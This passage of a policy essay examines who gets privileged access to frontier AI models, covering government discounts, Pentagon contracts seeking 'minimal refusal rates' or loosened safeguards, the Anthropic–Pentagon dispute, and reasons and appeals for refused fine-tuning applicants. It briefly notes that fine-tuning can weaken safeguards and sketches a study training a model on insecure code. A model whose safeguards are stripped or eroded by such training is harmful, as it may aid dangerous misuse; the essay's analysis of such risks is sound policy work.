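Ownership is a better guide than nationality because a government can order a company it controls to hand over data or a login, and the company may have no lawful way to refuse. The government has much less power over a citizen who works for a hospital in Toronto, though it might threaten relatives at home. Location helps a developer judge whether it can investigate a customer and whether anyone would prosecute a crime. Once the developer knows an applicant's ownership, location, project and security, nationality adds little, except in the rare case where there is evidence about the particular person.

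A government might still want a blunt country rule for an extremely dangerous model while it works out something better. It could set an end date and exempt people whom it or an ally has already cleared. But the country rule is hard to defend on safety grounds when a laboratory wants to train a model on tuberculosis reports, unless the law forbids the developer to supply that country or the developer has reason to think the laboratory isn't what it appears to be.

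## Do governments and defense agencies get better terms?

American public bodies get much better terms than the laboratory in Minsk. OpenAI sells them access to its models at half price and approves them as a group for a restricted cybersecurity service. Anthropic has built a set of models that only US national security agencies may use. Most of these privileges cover using models rather than customizing them, and in the few known cases of customization, the developer seems to have done the training itself.

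| Privilege | Example | Who gets it | Use or customization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower price | No license fee and half-price use of OpenAI's models | US federal, state, local and tribal bodies | Use |
| Early or easier access | Automatic approval for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Every verified US government body | Use |
| Fewer refusals | Google's reported agreement to adjust its filters on request | The Pentagon | Use, unless Google retrains the model |
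| Models trained for the agency | Anthropic's Claude Gov | US national security agencies | Customization, probably by Anthropic's own staff |

### Half price and automatic approval

On September 10, 2026, OpenAI announced a discount for every level of American government. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), public bodies pay half the usual price for usage and no license fee, which is normally $15 per user per month. The offer includes GPT-6 Astra, runs from October 1, 2026 to the end of 2028, and has no minimum commitment. About 23 million people work for the bodies that qualify.

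Suppose a town has 40 employees who together would use $500 worth of ChatGPT a month at standard prices. The town would normally pay $13,200 a year, with $7,200 for licenses and $6,000 for use. Under the offer it would pay $3,000, or 77% less. A private firm with the same number of employees and the same use would pay the full $13,200 on the standard terms.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government, says the deal saves taxpayers money and that its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion so far. The deal also makes sense for OpenAI as a way to win customers. A GSA official said earlier offers had let agencies try AI before committing to a lengthy purchase, and a county that has rebuilt its paperwork around ChatGPT will find it hard to leave when the discount ends. The discount covers only what OpenAI calls "eligible first-party usage", so an agency that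 uses the models through another company's software may pay more.

OpenAI also approves every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, an access level for people who defend computer systems, and charges them half price. Agencies that want Daybreak Red, which covers work such as proving that an attack succeeds, still have to request it and pay the standard rate.

A town qualifies for Daybreak Blue because it is a local government. The announcement mentions no check on how well the town protects its accounts, and a small town's login may be easier to steal than a security firm's. The benefit could still outweigh that risk, because local governments run water systems and emergency services that need defending. Neither the discount nor the approval includes permission to train a model.

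### Military users often wait longer

When OpenAI (2025) launched its government program, it promised "insight into what's coming next". Advance notice of new products helps an agency plan, but it doesn't let the agency use them early.

The armed forces can get a model long after the public does. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's list of tools for unclassified work only after months of security testing. It arrived on GenAI.mil, the military's AI portal, on August 31, 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cited an unnamed US official who used a paid Claude account at home to do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil offered no API, and the official couldn't build agents on it. This is one person's estimate, but it shows that the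 military can end up with a worse tool than the public has, even as a favored customer.

### Fewer refusals

An ordinary model may refuse to discuss a document marked secret, because most people who have such a document aren't authorized to have it. But an intelligence analyst works with secret documents all day. Anthropic says its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", a narrow change that fits the customer's job.

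The Pentagon has obtained broader changes from other companies. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, February 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available for unclassified military work without their ordinary safeguards. In April 2026, Google signed a deal for classified work and agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to The Information, cited in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026).

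OpenAI describes its classified work for the Defense Department differently. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the department, the company says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and doesn't supply "guardrails off" models. The February report was about unclassified systems, so both accounts could be true.

Contract documents have since raised doubts. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, described a heavily redacted contract in which the Pentagon seeks a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The contract expands a 2025 pilot contract worth up to $200 million. A separate document shows that on February 6, 2026, both sides signed an expanded contract with the same version number.

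OpenAI says the released text was an early Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't include it. But Biddle's news organization, The Intercept, had requested only final contracts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version, then said hours later to disregard that. The public can't yet tell which account is right. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse anything, which is a much bigger request than asking for one that will read secret documents.

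A lower refusal rate doesn't require customization. Without changing the weights, a developer can loosen a separate filter or edit the standing instructions that accompany each prompt. The reports on Google mention settings and filters, which suggests that Google didn't retrain Gemini. Anthropic hasn't said how it made Claude Gov refuse less.

### Models trained for an agency

Claude Gov is the clearest example of customization for a government. Anthropic announced the models in June 2025, and a person familiar with the models said they could work in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). Anthropic says it built them using feedback from government customers and that they are better at understanding intelligence documents and languages important to national security. Filters alone can't produce these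 improvements, so Anthropic probably trained the models further. The agencies influenced the result, but there is no sign that they could choose the training data or run training themselves.

OpenAI's 2025 government program included "custom models for national security" on a limited basis. In the launch announcement, OpenAI didn't explain how an agency would qualify or how extensively the models could be customized. OpenAI's account of its 2026 classified agreement doesn't mention custom training.

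The Pentagon's description of ChatGPT Mil, the version on its portal, lists chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, as quoted in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). None of these features requires another specially trained model, though the name suggests one. A custom GPT is a saved set of instructions and documents, and making one leaves the model's weights unchanged. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports that data from the service won't be used to train OpenAI's models.

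A Pentagon plan from March 2026 would go much further. The Decoder reported that AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data by combining a copy of the model with the data in an accredited data center. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would need a security clearance to see any of it. The Pentagon planned to try the method on unclassified data first. No one has publicly confirmed that training on classified data has begun.

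Until then, models could read classified documents but could not be trained on them. An agency can keep a document out of the prompts of people who aren't cleared to read it, but a model trained on the document might repeat its contents to anyone who uses it. The agency might therefore need separate versions of the model for staff with different clearances.

### The case for privileged agencies

Training a model for classified work takes very little away from anyone else. A startup that has no intelligence reports loses nothing when Anthropic trains a model to handle them. The work also has to happen in secure facilities with cleared staff, so no developer could offer it as a self-serve product. These are much better reasons for restricting access than Microsoft has for its license threshold.

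Public duties are a good reason for a discount. OpenAI reports that Georgia's revenue department cut the time to digitize a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes, and that the CDC, the US public health agency, now produces most first reports on the research literature in under half an hour. These are a seller's success stories, but if they are roughly right, taxpayers gain a lot. The gains came from using the models, so they don't show that agencies need privileged training. The offer also doesn't extend to nonprofit hospitals, although they have public duties too.

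Defensive need is a stronger reason for early or less restricted use. OpenAI argues that the military needs strong models because potential adversaries are adopting AI. In cybersecurity, defenders clearly benefit from going first because they have to find a flaw before an attacker does. The same reasoning applies to a private power company, so it supports giving defenders priority whether or not they are part of a government.

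One reason to trust agencies with looser safeguards is that they also answer to courts and legislatures. But that oversight was limited for military AI when the main agreements took effect. Axios reported in April 2026 that Congress was far from passing safeguards for military AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to require thorough checks of an AI system before an agency awards a contract. Without such checks, outsiders can infer little about what a customized model will do from an agency's legal duty to behave well.

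### Secrecy and use against citizens

Outside researchers can't test Claude Gov, because only people who work in classified environments may use it. Anthropic says the models went through the same safety testing as its other models. But outsiders have shown, using commercially available models, that training for one purpose can weaken safeguards elsewhere. If teaching Claude to discuss secret documents also made it more willing to help with something dangerous, the public would depend on Anthropic or the agencies to notice and disclose it.

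Contracts are also hard to examine. The Intercept (2026) had to sue to get documents from the 2025 pilot contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The documents included one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, but the other companies' equivalent contracts were still to come.

Publishing even part of a contract can improve it. When OpenAI announced its classified agreement on February 28, the terms barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After widespread criticism, OpenAI announced new language on March 2 that also prohibits deliberately tracking Americans with commercially purchased data. OpenAI added that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement. Outsiders could object to the first version because OpenAI had published some of it, but they still couldn't check the whole contract. The Intercept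 (2026) complained that month that OpenAI had released "only snippets".

The published clauses leave room for argument. One bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, which may not cover information it collects about Americans while watching someone else. Another stops the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they later change, and that its models run only in the cloud, so nobody can install them in a weapon. That is a good answer to the fear of future changes, but it doesn't address what the current rules already allow, and critics quoted in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) doubt that those rules are strong enough.

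Google seems to have less control. Its contract says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, according to The Information, as relayed by China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026).

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The dispute over Anthropic's limits concerned the use of its models rather than their customization, but it is the best available test of whether a developer can hold a government to conditions. Anthropic started from a strong position. According to a Reuters report cited in Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems in early 2026, and the government still had to follow Anthropic's usage policies there. Anthropic had loosened its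 terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the events as described in the later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Dario Amodei until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused the day before the deadline. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) notes that the government more often uses this label for companies suspected of ties to hostile states.

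OpenAI reached its classified agreement on February 27, the day after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI opposed the label and asked the government to offer every developer the same terms. Tom's Hardware reported that about 70 OpenAI employees signed a letter of solidarity with Anthropic. By May, the Pentagon had agreements for classified systems with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*.

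Employee protests didn't stop these deals. In 2018, Google's staff pushed the company into dropping Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's leaders kept the 2026 agreement even though close to 600 employees opposed it.

Courts have disagreed about the label, which the Pentagon imposed under two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the Pentagon's action under the other law in a 2–1 decision. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

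Developers treat their control over a hosted model as a safeguard, but the court accepted that this control can also endanger the customer. An agency that agrees with Katsas has a reason to demand its own trained copy, or the weights themselves, so that the developer can't change the model later.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed a rehearing and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The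 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

Anthropic did have some power. It kept its limits, and the Pentagon couldn't replace Claude quickly. The 180 days ran out on September 2. On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake.

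But the Pentagon could both stop buying from Anthropic and bar contractors from using Claude in their defense work, so Anthropic stood to lose sales to companies that had no dispute with it. No hospital or startup can make that threat. The Pentagon also now has several suppliers, so it can drop any one of them more easily. Even a developer with a small defense contract could therefore have a strong reason to give way, and the next request might be for a model trained to refuse less.

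This case complicates the complaint that developers have too much discretion over their customers, because Anthropic used its discretion to restrain a government and the government punished it. People who think officials, rather than companies, should decide how the military uses AI may prefer that outcome. Yet a cabinet secretary made the demand and set a three-day deadline, without any new law from Congress.

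### Local governments and foreign agencies

American counties get better terms for using OpenAI's models, but not for training them. For example, a county with 300 employees might want a model that sorts building-permit applications by its own rules. It can prompt GPT-6 Astra at half price but can't fine-tune it, and the national security programs offer nothing for a permit office. The county could fine-tune Gemini 3.8 Flash, as a startup could.

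Foreign agencies don't get OpenAI's discount or automatic approval, and Claude Gov is only for US national security customers. A Danish tax office has public duties, secure buildings and legislative oversight, just as Georgia's revenue department does. An American company can reasonably give its own country's military priority, but Georgia's department pays half as much as the Danish office because GSA made a deal for American buyers, not because of national defense. The Danish office could try to negotiate its own deal, and its security staff may benefit from Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, OpenAI's $1 billion worldwide program of subsidized access and training.

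Customization is hardest for a foreign defense ministry. If it wanted an American developer to train a closed model on its secrets, it would have to trust the company's staff with them or find a way to keep the staff from seeing them. It would also risk losing the finished model to an export order like the one in June. Some ministries will decide that a weaker model on their own machines is safer.

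## Can a refused applicant get reasons and an appeal?

An applicant that OpenAI turns down for Daybreak, its restricted cybersecurity program, usually can't find out why or get the decision reviewed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't promise individual reasons for a refusal, or a review by someone outside the company, in any of their main access programs. Anthropic comes closest to a fair procedure, but in a cybersecurity program that covers using its models, not customizing them. The law offers little help, because the rules that require banks and online marketplaces to explain their decisions mostly don't apply to fine-tuning.

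### The argument from unaccountable discretion

A developer that runs a trusted-customer tier writes the admission rules, judges applicants against them and can change them at any time. It may also sell a product that competes with an applicant's. Because it doesn't have to explain its decisions, it could refuse a start-up for being a rival and send it the same short email it would send a fraudster with a forged passport. A city that licenses taxis usually divides these powers among a council that writes the rules, an office that applies them and a court that hears complaints, none of which runs a taxi company. Critics conclude that no developer should hold all of these powers, however good its intentions.

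Critics sometimes confuse the complaint that developers decide badly with the complaint that nobody can contest their decisions. If a developer refused ten laboratories last year and an inquiry later found that all ten refusals were right, that would reassure anyone who doubted the developer's judgment. But the laboratories had no way of knowing at the time that the refusals were right, and an eleventh laboratory, which the developer had mistaken for another organization, would have no way to correct the error.

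Good decisions may not be enough. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else can interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never does. The servant of a kind master still has to keep the master happy. On this view, power is acceptable when the people subject to it can effectively contest how its holder uses it. A researcher who keeps quiet about a model's faults for fear of losing access is in much the same position as the servant, even if the developer would never have taken offense.

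A bakery can also turn customers away without giving reasons, but they can go to another bakery. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that one decision-maker's arbitrary choice usually wrongs nobody, and that the moral problem arises when the same arbitrary standard shuts a person out of a whole range of opportunities. The complaint about unexplained refusals is therefore weak when it comes from a company that could train an equally good model elsewhere. It is much stronger from a researcher who has to study one particular model, or from anyone whom several developers refuse because of a shared list.

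If a developer refuses a firm because it has fewer than 5,000 licenses, that is a complete explanation, and the firm can appeal only the count. But if it refuses an applicant to protect the public, it is judging that applicant on the public's behalf. The Digital Rights Foundation was objecting to this kind of judgment when it criticized private companies for deciding who counts as a "legitimate" user. A developer that justifies a refusal on public safety grounds can fairly be asked to show that it looked at the right evidence.

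Kembery and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies may lack the incentive to govern access responsibly. They wanted frontier developers to publish full access policies within about a year, with criteria for extending, withdrawing and withholding each kind of access. They also suggested that governments consider how to help people who lose access they relied on. Two years later, no leading developer appears to have published such a policy for customization.

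### Seven checks on current practice

An applicant needs to know the rules, who applies them and when to expect an answer. After a refusal, the applicant needs reasons, a chance to correct errors and someone independent to complain to. Outsiders need figures on refusals to see whether the whole system is fair. The table applies these seven checks to four programs, only one of which is for customization.

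| Check | OpenAI organization verification (use) | GPT-5 training at Microsoft (customization) | OpenAI Daybreak (use) | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program (use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Clear on documents, vague on eligibility | None | Broad factors | Detailed |
| Named decision-maker | No | No | No | No, though the US government helps review the top tier |
| Time limit | No | No | No | Targets for the two lower tiers |
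| Written reasons | Only a general list of common faults | None promised | No details | None promised |
| Chance to correct errors | Only if the notice offers one | None described | Sometimes another attempt | New application after seven days |
| Independent review | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Public figures on refusals | None | None | None | None |

Microsoft's program does worst on reasons and appeals. Microsoft handles requests to train GPT-5 through its account teams, so a company without one has nobody to ask. A company that asks and hears nothing hasn't formally been refused, so it has no decision to appeal. Microsoft would have to let anyone apply and treat silence after a fixed period as a refusal before reasons or appeals could help.

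OpenAI's organization verification, which once controlled access to reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, has clear rules about documents. OpenAI lists common reasons for failure, such as a blurry ID, a name that doesn't match the records, a technical fault, or an organization that doesn't meet "current eligibility requirements", but a refused company has to guess which one applies. A blurry photo is easy to fix, but an ineligible company could waste weeks replacing valid documents.

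The criteria are harder to apply for Daybreak, which gives approved customers fewer refusals on security work. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An unknown firm could hardly prove that it meets the last criterion, and almost any decision OpenAI made on it would be defensible. To its credit, OpenAI says that no purchase or contract guarantees access. *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI's application form for organizations, requires applicants to answer the company's questions before and after admission, but applicants have no right to ask why OpenAI turned them down.

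### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic lists what applicants need for each of the three tiers of its *Cyber Verification Program*. A firm that tests clients' defenses can qualify for the middle tier, Red Team Access, with one recognized credential, such as full membership of an international forum of security teams. A smaller firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its services, employs two certified testers and has done recent work. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval, but a small firm can tell in advance what it is missing, which it can't do with GPT-5 training at Microsoft.

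Anthropic aims to decide on lowest-tier applications within two days and middle-tier ones within two weeks, although it admits middle-tier reviews are running late. It sets no target for the top tier, which covers attacks on systems such as power grids. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one get lower-tier access while the review continues. This is a good way to reduce the harm from delay, and it would work just as well for fine-tuning.

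The procedure is weaker after a refusal. Applicants can download their application but can't edit it after submission, and they must wait seven days to reapply. A firm that uploaded the wrong certificate for the middle tier could lose about five weeks: two for the first review, one waiting, and two for the second review. The new application also goes back to Anthropic, which doesn't promise that a different person will read it.

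In October, Anthropic also listed five factors that might explain a refusal: the nature of the organization's work, whether Anthropic can verify it, the legal environment, who the work is ultimately for, and the tier requested. It said it was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The newer version of the page gives much more detail about evidence but drops this list from its advice to refused applicants. This is a loss because a contractor whose certificates are all in order could now be refused because of its customers without realizing that they mattered.

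### Mistakes with no way out

Complaints on OpenAI's developer forum show how a simple error can become permanent. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer described using a Taiwanese ID in Chinese for an account with an English name. The system found a mismatch and locked, so the developer couldn't submit a passport even after changing the account to match its English name. According to *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch*, a company got stuck because one employee started the check and another person's ID was scanned. Both accounts are one-sided, but neither describes anything dangerous, and a clerk with permission to reopen the file could have resolved either in minutes.

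Another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, concerns the program now called Daybreak. A security researcher at a large company passed the identity check but failed the application. Anthropic had immediately approved the same person for its own program, and OpenAI had approved a teammate after several attempts on different devices. An OpenAI support worker replied that the process "does not support retries or appeals". OpenAI's guidance now gives some applicants another attempt. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, however, a Korean applicant reported being blocked before the ID check began and said support staff couldn't reveal the criteria.

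Some refused applicants do get help. In the forum thread *"Organization could not be verified"*, a user said OpenAI had reset a failed check, after which the organization passed. A reset is different from overturning a decision, but it is just as useful to someone who is stuck. However, this help seems to go to people who find the right thread and attract an employee's attention. A formal correction procedure would give the same help to companies that don't read the forum.

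OpenAI corrected a fault in Daybreak Blue verification, removed access from the affected individual accounts, and apologized. It told those users to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. The fault may have admitted people OpenAI hadn't properly checked, in which case checking them again was reasonable. But the users lost access because of OpenAI's error, and OpenAI could have let them keep limited access while it reviewed them.

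Customers the companies have already admitted get more protection. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a form for appealing an account closure. An appeal is of little use without reasons, though. A developer in Kazakhstan wrote in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* that OpenAI closed their organization's account in March 2026 without naming a violation, then rejected an appeal in less than a day and ruled out any more. If this is accurate, the developer had to appeal without being told what the alleged violation was.

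### European rules for platforms

The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 contains much of what a fair procedure needs. An online marketplace that suspends or removes a seller must give a statement of reasons that refers to the specific facts. The seller can use a free complaints process and, if that fails, go to a mediator. Larger platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how long they take to process them.

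The EU's P2B Regulation almost certainly doesn't cover fine-tuning. It protects businesses that reach consumers through an intermediary, and *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026) explains that the intermediary must have a contract with both the business and the consumer. A company that fine-tunes a model and builds an app on it has a contract with the model's developer, but the app's users normally don't. An app store inside a chatbot might qualify. Even then, the duty to give reasons protects sellers already on the platform, not applicants it refuses.

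The regulation may not last long either. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU law, arguing that newer laws had made much of it redundant. (A separate omnibus on AI rules has already taken effect.) The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026) reports that national governments had made substantial progress toward agreement on this part by June. They settled their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they would negotiate with the European Parliament. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that a split in the largest party group had paused work in Parliament. The repeal is not yet law, so the 2019 rules still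 apply.

Göhsl points out that the Digital Markets Act borrows some of its definitions from the regulation, so lawmakers will have to rewrite those definitions if they repeal the regulation. He wants the new definitions to cover AI agents and chatbots that answer search questions. Neither change would help someone who wants to fine-tune a model, but lawmakers could at the same time add a duty to explain refusals of access.

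The Digital Services Act, which mainly regulates how online services handle illegal and prohibited content, might help some existing fine-tuning customers. A service that stores customers' files must give reasons when it suspends an account over their content. A fine-tuning service stores training data, so a European customer who loses an account over a training file could argue that this rule applies, but a refused applicant has no account to suspend. The Act gives stronger protections to users of online platforms that spread users' content to the public. They can complain through a process that can't be fully automated, then go to an independent dispute body whose decision isn't binding. A private fine-tuning service isn't a platform of that kind.

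European data protection law may come closer to giving individuals reasons and an appeal. It gives people rights when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In a 2025 case, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data. An independent researcher in Vienna who fails an automated identity check for a fine-tuning service could make a similar argument, if losing the service counts as a significant effect. A university or company couldn't, because the law protects only people's data.

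### What American banks must tell refused borrowers

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to approve it, refuse it or make a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan. A lender that refuses a consumer must give the specific reasons or tell the consumer of the right to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. If the lender relied on a credit report, another law lets the consumer see the report and dispute errors in it.

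These laws cover credit, so they give a refused fine-tuning applicant no rights. But they show that a business can explain millions of refusals a year and still choose whom it serves. Lenders also worry about fraud, and they don't have to publish the formula behind a score. A similar notice would have helped the Taiwanese developer, who needed only a clear statement of the problem and a way to submit the passport. It would help less in a disagreement about risk, because American credit law doesn't provide an independent appeal against a lender's judgment.

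### An appeal by a university group

Suppose a developer opens a vetted research tier for fine-tuning its newest model, and the professor and three doctoral students from the earlier example apply. Their application says they will "study harmful behavior after fine-tuning". That could describe a safety experiment or an attempt to remove the model's safeguards, so the developer is right to refuse the application as it stands. A workable procedure could be as follows.

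| Day | What happens | Existing practice it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The developer refuses and explains what is unclear | US credit notices, which allow 30 days |
| 21 | The group supplies the missing facts | EU platform complaints |
| 35 | The developer offers a narrower grant, which starts at once | Anthropic's lower tier during review; a lender's counteroffer |
| 80 | An outside reviewer decides whether the remaining refusal was fair | Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act |

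In its notice, the developer says it can't tell what the training data contain or who will use the finished model. It names the office that made the decision and lists the information that would resolve these concerns. The group replies that it will train the model on 5,000 examples of insecure code, give access only to its four members, and publish its results but not the model's most dangerous answers.

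The developer is now satisfied about the purpose but still worried about its newest model. It offers to let the four named people train the previous model, and will delete the tuned versions after a year. The students can start work. But the group wants to know how the newest model behaves and can't learn that from an older one, so it accepts the offer and asks for a review of the rest of its request.

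The reviewer shouldn't work for the developer, a competitor or the university. The reviewer would see the whole file, including safety tests that the group can't see, and check whether the developer had the facts right, followed its published criteria and treated similar applicants alike. If the developer had let a software company train the newest model on similar code a month earlier, it would need a good explanation for refusing the university. If the developer's tests showed that such training made the newest model much better at attacking real systems, the reviewer should uphold the refusal and tell the group as much as is safe.

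It is harder to say whether the reviewer's decision should bind the developer. An outsider who has spent two days on a file could be badly wrong about a catastrophic risk. A sensible compromise would let the reviewer order the developer to correct factual errors and reconsider, but leave the final decision on serious danger with the developer. If the developer rejected the reviewer's advice, it would have to disclose that. A binding decision makes more sense when the applicant competes with the developer and the reviewer finds no serious danger, because the developer then has an obvious reason to refuse again.

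The developer should also publish yearly figures on applications, refusals, waiting times and successful appeals, broken down by type of applicant. An investigator could then see whether competitors or small universities do worse than other applicants. If a program has only a dozen applicants, the breakdown might identify them, so the developer could give it to the reviewer instead of publishing it.

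### Would reasons help attackers?

A detailed explanation can show an attacker what to change, so the developer shouldn't tell someone with a forged passport which flaw revealed the forgery. But "we could not confirm that this document is genuine" gives an honest applicant something to act on and reveals little. Anthropic already publishes a long list of the evidence it wants, which suggests it doesn't think its criteria have to be secret. If even a general reason would expose an investigation, the developer could give it only to the outside reviewer.

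Unlimited new applications may be more dangerous than an appeal because each one, like each new training job, gives an attacker another chance. If an attacker had a 10% chance of approval per attempt and applied every nine days, with each application reviewed afresh, they would have about a 99% chance of getting in within a year. An appeal adds only one more review of the same file, and the reviewer can see the first refusal and any answers the applicant has changed.

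### Cost and urgency

The hypothetical check described earlier, which refused about 500 honest applicants and 9 harmful ones, can give a rough idea of what appeals are worth. Suppose 300 of the honest applicants and all 9 harmful ones appeal, and each appeal costs the developer $500, for a total of $154,500. The reviewer admits 80% of the honest applicants, or 240, but also wrongly admits 10% of the harmful ones, or 0.9 on average. If each wrongful refusal costs an honest applicant $10,000, the appeals save honest applicants $2.4 million.

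On these figures, appeals are worthwhile unless the average harmful applicant would do more than about $2.5 million of damage. If the reviewer wrongly admits only 1% of harmful applicants, that limit rises to about $25 million. Appeals are therefore clearly worth the money for ordinary customization if the reviewers are good. For a model that could help someone cause a disaster, it is probably better to limit appeals to correcting factual errors and offering narrower access than to give every applicant a full second chance.

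The developer can keep costs down by matching the procedure to the dispute. If it refused an application because of a blurry photograph, it can ask for another one without convening a panel. It could limit outside review to applicants whose identity it has confirmed and whose project it has refused on its merits. A small fee, refunded if the applicant wins, would discourage hopeless appeals, though the developer should waive it for students and very small firms.

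A refused applicant has no access while the appeal runs, so urgency is not much of a reason to deny appeals. The developer needs to act quickly mainly against customers it has already admitted, such as one whose stolen login is being used to train a model on malware. It should cut that customer off at once, explain within a few days and review the decision afterward. It should also freeze the customer's tuned model instead of deleting it until the appeal is over, because a customer who turns out to be the victim of the theft will need the model back.

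A duty to give reasons and hear appeals could backfire, as competition law might, if developers responded by closing their trusted-customer tiers. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by starting with duties that are easy to meet, such as published criteria, a deadline and a short statement of reasons. They could require outside review only once a program is large or its operator competes with the applicants. Applicants would still need these protections if a public body made the first decision, because officials can also make mistakes, such as misreading a Taiwanese ID.

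## Should regulators or standards bodies decide instead?

A public body or an independent assessor would have no commercial reason to keep out a developer's rival. But moving the decision to one wouldn't by itself give applicants clear rules, reasons or an appeal. In 2026 the US government began to influence which companies got new models early, and it published less about how to qualify than Anthropic does for its own cybersecurity program. This evidence concerns the use of models, and no government appears to have decided which customers may fine-tune one.

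### Four arrangements

A developer could keep the decision but publish its rules and stick to them. An industry body could write common criteria for each developer to apply to its own applicants. An accredited assessor could check an applicant once and issue a certificate that every developer accepts. Or a regulator could require customers to get a license from it before fine-tuning certain models.

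| Who decides | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Cost to a small applicant | Right of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, under published rules | Best on models and training jobs | Poor if the applicant is a rival | Days to weeks | Repeated for each developer | Only what the developer offers |
| Developer, under an industry body's criteria | Good | Poor if the largest developers write the criteria | Slow to write, quick to apply | Lower, with one set of paperwork | Whatever the body requires |
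| Accredited assessor | Good on identity and security, weaker on models | Depends on who pays | Weeks, but only once | One fee, possibly high | Could include a second assessor |
| Regulator | Best on crime and hostile states | No commercial rivalry, but political pressure | Probably slowest | Low if taxpayers cover it | Strongest, if a law provides it |

Nobody has tried industry criteria, certificates or licenses for fine-tuning customers, so the table gives judgments rather than results.

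Common criteria would spare a small firm from preparing different evidence for each developer. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is an obvious candidate to write them. But its members could choose criteria, such as having a full-time security team, that suit their biggest customers. They would also have to avoid agreeing on which companies to refuse, because such an agreement could break competition law.

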